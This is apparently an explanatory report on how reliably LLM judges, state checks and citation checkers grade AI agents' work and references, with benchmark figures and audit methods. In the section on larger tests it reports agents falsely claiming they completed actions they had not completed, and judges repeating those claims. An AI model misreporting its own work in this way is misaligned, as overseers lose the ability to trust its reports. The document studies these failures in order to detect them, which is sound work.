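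Some other evidence supports giving each kind of error its own line in the rubric. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) had judges grade an agent's tool calls either in free form or with separate marks for tool choice, arguments, call order and coverage of the request. With one pair of judge and agent, separate marks brought the judge's grades 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points closer to a program's. With another pair, the gain was smaller, and on hard requests separate marks slightly reduced agreement with the program.

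Giving graders a category for wrong actions also doesn't guarantee sound verdicts. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) asked judges of web-browsing agents directly whether the agent had taken unnecessary actions that might have side effects. A GPT-4o mini judge caught between 32% and 76% of the runs with side effects, depending on the input it received, but only about 7% of the runs it flagged had any.

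### A finding that never reaches the gate

The gate in Zhang and colleagues' study failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed condition in the test code. It did not use the judge's scores, so none of the 125 notes blocked anything. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121, all because the agent had not responded. It passed the other 260, including 144 where the judge had left a note about quality.

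We can therefore learn little about the judge from the headline figures. The 0 of 23 measures the gate, which would have scored zero even with a perfect judge. The 2 of 9 is harder to interpret. The conversation numbers show that this batch is part of the batch of 100, in which the gate failed nothing, so the two catches probably came from a separate log that records low scores.

Zhang and colleagues propose adding the missing categories and letting them fail a conversation, but they tested neither change. Failing every conversation that has a note would stop more than half of all conversations, including many good ones if many notes are false alarms. It would be safer to have a person read a sample of the notes first, and then fail conversations only for the kinds of notes that are usually right.

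One company studied one product with one judge, and it deliberately included many complicated orders in the test conversations. The percentages may not hold for ordinary customers, let alone for other products. But it is easy to check other systems for the wiring error by sending a few known bad cases through the whole pipeline to see whether the gate blocks them.

A grader's finding can also be lost before the verdict is recorded. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a task in which an agent had to find a mathematics paper and rename the file "answer.html". The judge searched for the file, confirmed that it did not exist and wrote that the agent had not created it, but the recorded verdict was a pass. The researchers suspect that the judge reached its output limit before giving a final verdict, or that the software that extracts verdicts picked up an earlier, incorrect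 one. Mohammadi's software would also have counted an unreadable answer as a clean verdict, although this never happened. A gate should hold work back when the verdict is missing or unreadable.

### How judges of agents do in larger tests

Mohammadi's step-checking judge made almost no errors on actions. Three larger benchmarks, with more varied tasks, are less encouraging.

Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 runs by web-browsing agents, had experts label them and tested 12 judges. No judge reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the runs each one passed had in fact failed. This isn't the false-pass rate, which is the share of failed runs that a judge passes. Judges often accepted the agent's account of what it had done, as they did in *Gaming the Judge*. One agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. Another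 agent was told to buy a box of cereal but stopped after putting it in the cart, and the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. The judges were models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so current models may do better.

One remedy is to let judges inspect the results of the agent's work directly. Shi and colleagues replayed finished runs to restore the files, databases and office documents to the state the agent had left them in, then gave judges tools to examine them. Averaged over all tasks, which also included web searches, F1 rose by about 13 points for both judges tested, though the separate error rates were less uniform.

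| Judge and type of work | False passes without tools | False passes with tools | False fails without tools | False fails with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, files | 42% | 38% | 34% | 25% |
| GPT-5 mini, databases | 46% | 35% | 26% | 29% |
| GPT-5 mini, spreadsheets | 37% | 9% | 35% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, files | 50% | 49% | 30% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, databases | 70% | 57% | 11% | 6% |
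| DeepSeek-V3.2, spreadsheets | 33% | 19% | 28% | 21% |

On file tasks, the tools helped DeepSeek recognise good work but barely reduced its false passes, and it still accepted half of the failed runs. Although F1 rose by 12 points, a shop that cares most about avoiding wrong payments would gain little. The spreadsheet results are much better, but they come from only 38 runs.

In most of the remaining errors, the judge had looked at the evidence. On file tasks, DeepSeek misread what a tool had returned in about 56% of its errors and drew the wrong conclusion from correct evidence in another 37%. In one task, the agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a folder, but it left one copy of each behind. The judge compared the files and worked out that a strict reading of the task required moving every copy, but it passed the run because it considered the agent's reading defensible.

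Verma and colleagues tested six judges on 3,808 generated workplace requests. They report that on hard requests without a reference answer, all six judges scored 77–82% whatever their size, and they call this a structural ceiling. The full results run from 69% to 85%, depending on which model acted as the agent. The percentage measures how close the judge's marks are to a program's marks, rather than accuracy, so a judge that gave full marks to everything would score the agent's average mark from the program. The judges may have done something like this, because the prompt without a reference answer made full marks the default. They gave the same mark 93% of the time without the reference and 79% with it, and the researchers attribute the higher figure to the prompt. When the researchers changed the default to half marks, the judges came 4 to 6 points closer to the program for the two weakest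 agents, but at most 1 point closer for the three strongest.

The program compares which tools the agent called, in what order and with which argument names, but not the arguments' values. It would give full marks to an agent that refunded $900 instead of $90.

### What a check of the final state settles

A state check is a program that compares the database or files an agent leaves behind with the expected result. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) grades customer-service agents this way. The check ignores everything the agent writes about its own work, so a persuasive memo cannot influence it. It determines whether the shop paid, how much and for which order. In Mohammadi's test set, a state check would catch all 125 faults that led to a wrong payment or escalation.

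It would also pass the other 175 faults. The database comparison in τ-bench can't show whether the agent executed the correct sequence of actions, because different sequences can end in the same database. A refund leaves the same payment on record whether or not the agent checked eligibility. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) rightly values the comparison for its unambiguous criteria, but is wrong to say that it captures whether the sequence was correct.

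State checks can also pass an empty answer, which is how the do-nothing agent scored 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks and beat an agent based on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. When nothing should change, the check needs a second condition, such as that the agent looked up the ticket and told the customer why it could not change the booking. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* also recommends that the expected result cover every acceptable end state, and that the program inspect both the records that should have changed and those that should not. Otherwise an agent could refund the right order, cancel another one by mistake and still pass.

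Skipped procedures are harder to count. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran three models on τ-bench and had a GPT-5 judge read the full transcripts of the runs that the benchmark had passed. The judge found at least one violation in many of these runs, from 27% for GPT-5 to 78% for Mistral-Large-3. On retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 succeeded more often than Kimi-K2-Thinking, 68% against 61%, but ranked below it when only successes without a violation were counted, 16% against 27%.

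The judge flagged a run for a single violation of any kind, including false statements about the policy, misreported data, ignored preferences and unanswered questions as well as wrong actions. In the airline cases, actions that broke the policy made up 24% to 35% of the violations, depending on the model. The researchers read all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and confirmed about 94% of them. This check supports the flags but does not measure how many violations the judge missed. GPT-5 also graded its own runs, and it scored best.

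State checks and other fixed rules can also reject good work. Cao and colleagues found τ-bench tasks whose expected result left out a legitimate alternative, so the check penalised agents that chose it. In Lù and colleagues' data, the benchmarks' official rules had a precision of 84%, higher than any judge's, but rejected 44% of the runs that experts considered successful. One rule required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park correctly.

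### Which check fits which action

A required step is usually the easiest thing to check, because a program can search the trajectory for it. In Mohammadi's test, the eight rules caught every refund without an eligibility check and raised no false alarms on the clean runs. Such rules should cover only the steps that must come before an action. Mohammadi later wrote a stricter rule that required the script's exact order of steps. It caught all 50 wrong-tool faults. But when the Qwen model ran the desk, the stricter rule also flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the original rules had passed, mostly because the agent had escalated a case more than once.

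| Kind of action | Check that fits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Payment, booking or change to a record | compare the final records, including those that should not change | whether the agent followed the procedure |
| Step that must come before another | a program that searches the trajectory for the step | whether the agent understood the result |
| Refusal, or leaving things as they are | a state check, plus evidence of the lookup and an explanation to the customer | whether the explanation is true |
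| Choice of tool or source that is hard to put into rules | a judge that reads every step and has instructions to check each one | false claims in the reply |
| Order that changes over several messages | compare the cart and the last proposal before and after each message | whether this works in practice, since Zhang and colleagues only propose it |
| Edit to a spreadsheet or document | a judge that can open the file | errors the judge sees but misreads |
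| Promise to a customer | compare each claim in the reply with the tool results | how well it works, since Mohammadi did not test a separate reply check |

A state check can run only after the action, so the shop should also have a program that blocks the refund unless the amount matches and the trajectory shows that the order passed an eligibility check. After the refund, a state check can confirm that the right customer received the money. A separate check can review the reply before the agent sends it.

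## How do graders miss invented or unsupporting citations?

The refund memo cites clause 7.4 of a policy that ends at section 6. A full citation check asks whether the source exists, whether its details match the citation, whether it is relevant to the claim, and whether it supports exactly what the claim says. The memo fails the first check, so the other three don't apply. The agent could have failed at any of the four, as these hypothetical variations show.

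| Question | A memo that goes wrong here | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | cites clause 7.4, but the policy ends at section 6 | looking up the clause number |
| Do the details match? | cites "clause 4.2, Late delivery", but the heading of clause 4.2 is "Damaged goods" | looking up the clause and comparing the heading |
| Is it relevant? | cites clause 3.1 correctly, but that clause sets delivery charges | reading the clause |
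| Does it support the claim? | cites clause 4.2 for a refund after 45 days, but the clause allows only 30 | reading the clause closely and comparing it with the claim |

A program can answer the first question and most of the second, although someone has to decide which differences, such as a shortened heading, are harmless. The last two questions need a reader, either a person or a judge.

The shop can rely on lookups because it has its whole policy. But no database contains every academic paper or court decision, so a failed search may mean only that the database is incomplete.

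A grader that can't look anything up has to rely on its memory, which is poor for citations. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) described legal disputes to 21 language models and asked for the authorities the court had cited. No model scored above 7 out of 100. In low-scoring answers, 20 of the 21 models named specific authorities more than 94% of the time instead of admitting they did not know. Some of those may have been real cases that the court did not cite, so this figure does not measure how often the models invented citations. Telling the models to admit uncertainty made them decline more often but did not make their citations more accurate.

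### Existence and details

The *HALLMARK* benchmark by Kim and colleagues tests only the first two questions. It contains 2,526 references, 1,036 of them genuine. The rest contain errors of 14 types, from placeholder author names to titles that differ from the real one by a word or two. The table shows results on the largest part of the benchmark, which has 1,119 references. The last column is the false-fail rate.

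| Checker | Faulty references flagged | Genuine references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Program that only looks up DOIs | 21.8% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no search | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no search | 90.6% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.1, no search | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.1 with three databases | 96.7% | 47.8% |
| Two-stage design | 99.0% | 3.7% |

A DOI is a permanent identifier for a publication. A grader that looks up DOIs will catch an invented one, but will miss a real DOI attached to the wrong title or an invented reference with no DOI. A missing DOI doesn't show that a reference is invented, since fewer than half of the genuine references had one.

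The models without search caught nearly all of the crude errors. They had the most trouble with swapped author lists and slightly altered titles, because catching these requires exact knowledge of the real paper. Many also treated unfamiliar papers as invented. On papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1's false-fail rate rose from 41.1% to 75.9%.

Giving the models search made them reject more genuine references. Claude Sonnet 4.6's false-fail rate rose from 12.7% to 43.1% when it could call a reference-checking program. Kim and colleagues found that models with search tended to flag a reference as soon as one lookup returned no match, although each database is missing many genuine papers.

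If each of three databases contains 90% of genuine papers and the gaps are unrelated, a checker that flags any reference missing from at least one database will flag 27% of genuine papers (1 − 0.9³). A checker that flags only references missing from all three will flag 0.1%. The gaps in real databases overlap, so the second figure would be higher in practice, but the first rule is still clearly wrong. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if it is missing from every source or its details conflict with a source, and sending other doubtful references to a person.

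Their two-stage design first uses a program called bibtex-updater to compare each reference with databases and mark it as verified, faulty or uncertain. Only the uncertain ones go to a language model, which can make up to five lookups. If the model's result is also uncertain, the design flags the reference. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, the design caught 99.0% of faulty references with a false-fail rate of 3.7%.

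These figures are probably too favourable. The researchers developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark's list of error types, so the benchmark partly tests for the errors the program was built to find. They present the result as an upper bound and have not tried the design with anyone else's first-stage program.

The ranking also depends on whether a real paper cited with the wrong details counts as an invented citation. If flags on four such error types count as false accusations, bibtex-updater alone ranks above the two-stage design. A checker can avoid this dispute by reporting the first two questions separately. *CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) did this for 982 physics references, labelling each as correct, a real paper with wrong details, or a paper that does not exist. Its system searches for the closest real publication, then a language model compares the two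 records. Its F1 was 98.3 for non-existent papers and 81.7 for wrong details.

In this test, web search raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's F1, averaged over the three labels, from 55.1 to 78.3, and GPT-5.4's from 62.7 to 73.1. This is consistent with *HALLMARK*, where search also raised the share of faulty references that models caught. The harm there came from treating a single failed lookup as proof that a reference was faulty.

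Graders should label a wrong title separately from an invented source. Sixteen papers at leading AI conferences cite AugMix, a well-known method, under a title that its paper does not have. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) traced the wrong title to the citation button on OpenReview, a site that hosts conference papers, where the error may have begun. A grader would be right to report a wrong title here, but reporting an invented source would wrongly accuse all sixteen papers of fabrication.

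### How often a flag is right

Kim and colleagues consider 2% a realistic base rate of faulty references at a conference. In 1,000 references, 20 would then be faulty. At the rates in the table, Claude Opus 4.7 would flag 18 of those and 151 of the 980 genuine ones, so only about one flag in nine would be right. In general,

share of flags that are right = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

where b is the base rate, d the share of faulty references flagged, and f the false-fail rate. For the two-stage design, about one flag in three would be right. The false-fail rate matters most here. Even a checker that caught every faulty reference would be right only about one time in nine if it still flagged 15.4% of genuine ones.

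The base rate in published papers may be much lower than 2%. Xu and colleagues checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security. Their program searched several databases and then the web, and flagged a reference only if it found no closely matching title. After the researchers removed text-extraction errors, 2,530 flags remained. Sixteen people spent about a month reviewing them and found 739 invalid references, 1,301 genuine ones, and 490 that pointed to websites or other non-academic sources.

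So 29% of the program's flags were correct, even though the program and its reviewers confirmed only about one invalid reference in 3,000. At that base rate, about one in 500 flags from Opus 4.7 would be correct, and about one in 110 from the two-stage design. The program did better because it tried several sources before flagging a reference and wrongly flagged less than 0.1% of references.

The program probably missed many errors, though. It compares only titles, so a real title with invented authors passes. The researchers also read 400 references that the program had accepted and found no errors, but that result is consistent with an error rate of up to about 0.75%, or more than 16,000 missed errors in 2.2 million references.

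Checkers can also cause the errors they report. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) describes how identifiers lose spaces when a program extracts text from a PDF, which makes them look invented. Fragments of tables can look like references to papers that nobody can find.

### Clean tests and messy references

Such problems may partly explain why a checker can do well on tidy references and badly on real ones. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) built two test sets. The first has 3,586 genuine references and 2,500 that they altered or invented. The second has 2,889 genuine references and 467 faulty ones from real academic papers and records.

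| Checker | Faulty flagged, first set | Genuine flagged, first set | Faulty flagged, second set | Genuine flagged, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 0% | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 94% | 75% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 75% | 14% |
| GPTZero | 72% | 17% | 72% | 47% |
| *CiteAudit*'s own system | 97% | 4% | 95% | 5% |

GPT-5.2 flagged no genuine references in the first set, so anyone choosing a checker from those results might well pick it. In the second set, it flagged 1,379 of 2,889 genuine references. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged a smaller share of genuine references in the second set than in the first.

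The researchers nevertheless conclude that the first set represents real errors well. Their statistical test compares only the share of faulty references GPTZero caught, which was 72% in both sets. It does not cover genuine references, for which GPTZero's false-fail rate almost tripled in the second set. The first set may contain realistic errors, but it does not reproduce the mess in genuine reference lists.

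*CiteAudit*'s own system did best on the second set, but its developers also built the test. The system uses separate agents to extract the reference, search the web, search scholarly databases and compare the details. The current paper reports that it caught 444 faulty references and flagged 149 genuine ones. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* gives figures from an earlier version, in which the system caught all 467 faulty references and flagged only 100 genuine ones.

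Xu and colleagues asked 13 language models to check 100 references, half of them valid, and the results were more discouraging. The models were right 38% of the time on average, worse than the 50% or so expected from guessing. They accepted 54% of the invalid references and rejected 70% of the valid ones. The only model to beat guessing, Baidu's ERNIE, scored 56% by rejecting nearly everything, including 44 of the 50 valid references.

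A model that knew nothing about the references should score about 50%, so ignorance alone doesn't explain a result this low. Something in the sample or the scoring probably also lowered it. For instance, the valid references may have been unusually obscure. The researchers also turned on web search through another company's interface, which they warn may not have activated the models' full search tools. The test is good evidence against trusting a model's answer about whether a reference looks real, but it doesn't show much about how well a checker would do if it reliably retrieved the record and compared it with the reference.

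### Citations in court filings

Courts deal with all four questions, because a lawyer who cites a case also vouches for what it says. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) counted over 1,000 court filings with invented citations. They also asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to draft legal documents. The share of invented or mismatched citations fell from around 25% for early models to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Someone who checks AI drafts may therefore face a higher base rate of bad citations than someone who checks published papers. If so, a larger share of the flags will be right.

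To test checkers, Liu and colleagues assembled 1,300 legal excerpts. Most come from appeal briefs filed before 2022, and half of those have one of five types of planted error: a case that doesn't exist, a case name that doesn't match its reference, a wrong page number, an altered quotation, or a false account of what the court decided. The remaining excerpts are statements by language models about what real cases decided, which the researchers checked by hand.

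On the test portion, an agent based on GPT-5 that could search legal databases and the web found 84.4% of the errors, compared with 58.2% for GPT-5 without those tools. Only 40.8% of the agent's flags were right. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.8, found 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of its flags were right. About a quarter of all citations in the benchmark are faulty, so a larger share of both checkers' flags would be wrong on ordinary filings, where faulty citations are rarer.

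Incomplete databases again contributed to the errors. The test set included 132 correct citations that could not be found in CourtListener, a free archive of US court opinions. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as invented. GPT-5 flagged 25.0% and confirmed many of the others by searching elsewhere.

Graders also miss errors when their sources lack the text needed to check a citation. GPT-5's agent caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of false accounts of a decision, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers. About a fifth of the court opinions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. Many official page numbers are available only in commercial databases, and a stronger model can't check a page number that is missing from its sources.

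GPT-5 also missed errors because it reached its limit of 30 steps before checking the relevant citations. This caused 36.7% of its misses among the types of error that the researchers examined closely. A grader should report citations it didn't reach as unchecked. If it reports only the errors it found, the gate will treat the unchecked citations as correct.

### Reading the source

A lookup can't settle whether a source is relevant or supports the claim. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges can assess both when given the text of the cited page. They took a long report on 25 varied topics and altered about 60% of its claims, such as by changing a date, inflating a number or swapping cause and effect. This gave 624 claims, each paired with a cited web page. Six language models proposed the gold labels, and a person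 reviewed them all and settled the disagreements.

Eight judges then decided whether each page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. They rejected about 86% of the claims with the subtlest alterations and nearly 100% of those that stated the opposite of the truth. They were worse at recognising good citations. The share they wrongly failed for support ranged from 18% for GPT-5.4-mini to 47% for GPT-OSS-120B, and Leung and colleagues conclude that the judges' main problem is being too strict.

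That conclusion holds for the error rates, but not always for the number of errors. The cited page supported only 115 of the 624 claims. The published scores imply that GPT-OSS-120B rejected about 54 of the supported claims and accepted about 12 of the 509 unsupported ones. GPT-5.4-mini rejected about 21 supported claims and accepted about 71 unsupported ones. Its false-pass rate is only 14%, but it wrongly accepted more than three times as many claims as it wrongly rejected.

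Some of the bad citations the grader accepted were probably in unaltered claims. The researchers left about 40% of the claims unchanged, but only 18% of the pairs had support, so many of the original citations must have been faulty too. The high rejection rates for altered claims do not include these citations.

Judges seem to be bad at spotting fabrications mainly when they can't see the source. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, judges without the source did little better than guessing, and the 13 models that Xu and colleagues asked about references did worse. Leung and colleagues' judges were given the page and caught most of the altered claims. Access to the source seems to matter more than the judge's price, which varied by a factor of 49 but didn't predict accuracy.

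The comparison is indirect, because Leung and colleagues did not test any judge without the page. Some of their altered claims are also easy to reject from memory. One describes the Taylor series, a standard tool in calculus, as a finite sum, while the cited textbook defines it as infinite. A judge may be able to reject that claim without the textbook, but it would need the document to check how many days a private refund policy allows. The test also used only one report, and two of the eight judges had helped propose the gold labels.

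The judges were also too strict about relevance. They accepted between 43% and 72% of the pages as relevant, while 79% were relevant according to the gold labels. This was partly because the relevance question in the instructions included whether the page provided supporting information. The six labelling models had disagreed on 378 verdicts, and 263 of those concerned relevance, often because a page was on the right topic but contradicted the claim. In the refund case, clause 4.2 is relevant to a claim about damaged goods even if the memo states the wrong time limit.

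### The right document, the wrong page

A judge that has the cited text can still miss an unsupporting citation if it accepts a passage because it is on the right topic. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) took real citations from US court opinions and legal briefs. He replaced the cited case with an unrelated one in some and changed only the page number in others. The judge received the paragraph containing the citation, along with the text of the cited page or, if the citation gave no page, the whole cited document.

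Across 14 model configurations, judges caught 93–100% of the unrelated cases. They caught only 37–61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs. They typically missed a wrong page because it discussed a similar subject.

| Judge, on court opinions | Unrelated cases caught | Wrong pages caught | Good citations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 60.6% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 99.8% | 59.8% | 13.1% |
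| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.9% | 59.2% | 11.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% |

GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages, partly because it flagged so many citations of every kind. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught nearly as many and rejected about a third as many good citations. When Verma told the AI judges to check that the cited page itself supported the claim, they caught 10 to 28 percentage points more of the wrong pages in court opinions but also rejected more good citations.

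Some of the supposedly wrong pages may support the claim, since courts often discuss a point on more than one page. Three legal analysts labelled a sample of 23 citations from each collection, and on average they agreed with Verma's labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. A perfect judge would therefore probably not flag every changed page, but mislabelled pages can hardly explain misses of 40% or more.

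Leung and colleagues' judges may have done better because many of the altered claims in that test contradict the page, which gives the judge something specific to find. Verma left the claim unchanged and gave the judge a page that usually didn't address it. To reject such a citation, the judge has to detect that support is missing, even though much of the page's vocabulary suggests a match. The memo could cause the same problem if it cited clause 4.3, which covers exchanges of damaged goods, to support a refund that only clause 4.2 permits.

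### Reports full of working links

AI research tools now seem to cite pages that don't support their claims more often than pages that don't exist. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations. A program tested whether each link worked, and a judge decided whether the page was relevant and supported the claim. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39–77% of claims.

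For example, nearly all of GPT-5.4's links worked and 93.7% of the linked pages were relevant, but only 47.7% of its claims passed the support check. A grader that only opened the links and skimmed the pages would find almost nothing wrong.

When the researchers let the models search more, by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92%. The researchers think models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources. If so, a long list of real sources is weak evidence that the work was done carefully.

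The support figures may be too low. A judge as strict as those in the later study by Leung and colleagues would reject many good citations. The program also applies a citation at the end of a passage to every preceding sentence without its own citation, so it may test a sentence against a page that was not cited to support it. The researchers calibrated the judge by reviewing 50–100 of its verdicts but do not report its error rates.

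*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises a study of medical answers by Wu and colleagues, in which 50–90% of the responses from seven models were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. The paper also describes an experiment by van Dort and Heuss, who examined the internal workings of a model that answers from retrieved documents. They found that whether the model attached a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

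### What to ask the judge

The instructions for checking whether a quotation supports a claim should tell the judge not to fill gaps with its own knowledge. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tests clinical answers, gives the judge the question, one claim and the quotation cited for it. The judge may use the question to understand who the claim is about, but only the quotation counts as evidence. If the quotation doesn't fully support the claim, the judge must decide whether the claim overstates a point in the quotation or adds one that isn't there.

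If clause 4.2 allows refunds for 30 days, a memo that cites it for 45 days overstates it, and the number needs correcting. A memo that cites the clause as also covering return postage adds a claim, which may need another source.

The clinical judge must also choose the less favourable verdict whenever it can't decide between two. This is sensible if an unsupported claim could harm a patient, but it will increase false fails, which are already common. The shop could send doubtful cases to a clerk instead.

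The judge also needs to see the right part of the source, because an abstract may claim more than the full text does. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate how strongly papers stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. A judge that sees only the abstract may therefore pass a claim that is stronger than the discussion supports.

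### Reviewers who do not look up the references

People can check all four questions, but often check none. The best-known case is GPTZero's audit of papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, reports that the company confirmed at least 100 invented references. Fortune (2026) puts the number of affected papers at 53 or more, while The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* gives 51. At least three reviewers had assessed each paper.

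GPTZero sells the detector it used for this audit. That detector flagged 47% of the genuine references in *CiteAudit*'s second set, so the accuracy of GPTZero's count depends on how carefully the company confirmed each flag. But a larger audit by Xu and colleagues, which included a month of manual review, makes the figure plausible. They found at least one invalid reference in 1.61% of the 2025 papers they examined, compared with about 1.1% in GPTZero's scan.

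Neither figure is the reviewers' false-pass rate, because calculating that requires knowing how many submissions contained invented references, including those that reviewers rejected. AI is also not responsible for every case. From 2020 to 2024, an average of about 0.9% of papers already had invalid references, and some of those papers are older than ChatGPT.

Xu and colleagues also surveyed researchers and received 94 usable responses. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 23 (77%) said they did not check references thoroughly, and 24 (80%) had never suspected an invented reference in a submission. Authors are not a reliable safeguard either. Although 91.5% of respondents held authors primarily responsible for accuracy, 41.5% admitted to copying reference entries without checking them.

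Thirty reviewers is a small sample, and people who volunteer for a survey on citations may not be typical. They may also have overstated how careful they are. Still, their answers are consistent with the workload, since a paper often has 30 to 50 references and reviewers must also judge its methods and results.

Most reviewers had never suspected a fake reference, but that alone doesn't show they were careless. If one paper in 100 contains an invalid reference, a reviewer who reads ten papers a year will see one about once a decade. Someone who sees so few has little reason to look for them, and an invented reference with a plausible title and familiar authors doesn't look suspicious.

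## How is a grader tested, and how do its errors change the reported score?

The shop has to audit its grader on its own cases by comparing the grader's verdicts with gold labels. It can't take the error rates from a published study, because those rates depend on the model, the rubric, the evidence the grader receives and the kinds of mistakes the shop's agent makes.

In an invented example, the agent handles 1,000 refund requests, 900 of them correctly, and the grader gives these verdicts:

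| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refund is right** | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| **Refund is wrong** | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| **Total** | 915 | 85 | 1,000 |

The grader agrees with the gold label in 895 cases, or 89.5%. It rejects only 5% of the right refunds but passes 60% of the wrong ones. A rule that passed every refund would agree slightly more often, 90% of the time. Kappa is about 0.38, which is a warning, but it doesn't show which kind of error lowered it. Without an audit, the shop knows only that the grader passed 91.5% of refunds.

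### Deciding which errors matter

An audit needs a list of errors before anyone labels a case. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, recommend building the list from real failures. An expert reads trajectories, writes a free-form note on the first thing that went wrong in each, groups the notes into categories and counts the notes in each category. They suggest reading at least 100 trajectories and continuing until no new kinds of failure appear. They advise against writing graders for imagined errors, because nobody can predict all the ways a language model will fail.

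This works well for common errors, but an error that occurs in 1% of cases has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 trajectories. If an error would be costly, the shop shouldn't wait until it loses money to add it. The shop can also go through its written procedure and list what would happen if the agent skipped or botched each step.

Each error needs a definition that two people would apply the same way. Husain and Shankar prefer pass/fail labels to a five-point scale because people disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4 and often choose the middle to avoid a decision. For example, whether the agent paid without a passed eligibility check is easier to label than how well it followed the procedure.

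### Sampling passes as well as fails

A review of only the cases the grader failed will miss every false pass, even though errors are easier to find among those cases. In the example, 40 of the 85 failed refunds were graded wrongly, compared with about one in 15 of the passed ones.

A random sample of all cases includes both passes and fails, but few fails. The shop can instead sample the two groups at different rates. Suppose reviewers label all 85 fails and one in five of the 915 passes, which is 183. They would expect to find 12 wrong refunds and 171 right ones among those 183.

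Adding up the labelled cases without weighting them would give a false-pass rate of 12 out of 52, or 23%, and a false-fail rate of 45 out of 216, or 21%. Both figures are far off because each labelled pass represents five cases, while each labelled fail represents one. Multiplying the labelled passes by five gives 60 wrong passes and 855 right ones. The correct false-pass rate is therefore 60 out of 100, or 60%, and the correct false-fail rate is 45 out of 900, or 5%.

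In general, each labelled case gets a weight of 1 divided by its probability of selection. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) bases its study design on this weighting, with an LLM judge rating every case and people rating a sample. The weights are reliable because the team chooses the selection probabilities, so it must record them.

Weighting removes the distortion, but the estimate still varies by chance. Finding twelve wrong refunds among 183 passes is consistent with a false-pass rate from about 47% to 72%.

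If the grader gives a score instead of a verdict, reviewers can sample cases by score. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three sets of human preferences and on 19 question-answering systems. The researchers sorted the cases into ten bins by score, labelled the same proportion of each bin, and weighted each bin's average by its size. After that, the best simple correction based on the grader's scores reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%. Labelling some bins more heavily sometimes helped more, but it made the estimate worse when the grader gave confident scores to cases on which people's verdicts varied. An audit that neglected confident passes would have the same problem, since some of the most serious errors may be among them.

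Reviewers should also fix the sampling plan in advance. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most methods for combining human labels with a judge's scores assume that the choice of cases does not depend on labels already collected. A reviewer who finds a skipped check can usefully look for others like it, but should leave those extra cases out of the error-rate estimate.

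### Labelling without the verdict

Reviewers should not see the grader's verdict or its reasoning, because either could sway them. Zhang and colleagues removed the judge's scores, its notes on suspected bugs and the gate's verdict before having two people label 80 conversations with the coffee brand's ordering agent. The two agreed on 72 conversations (90%), with a kappa of 0.61. In seven of the eight disagreements, one had noticed a real defect that the other missed.

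Most of these disagreements were therefore oversights, which are best settled by going back to the transcript. Averaging the two labels would count a real defect as only half a defect. For another batch, Zhang and colleagues used a separate verifier to try to refute each suspected problem. It confirmed 85 of 147 and explicitly refuted 22. A careful audit needs both a second reader, to find faults the first one missed, and a verifier, to remove faults that were never there. It should also report how often the readers agreed before they discussed their labels.

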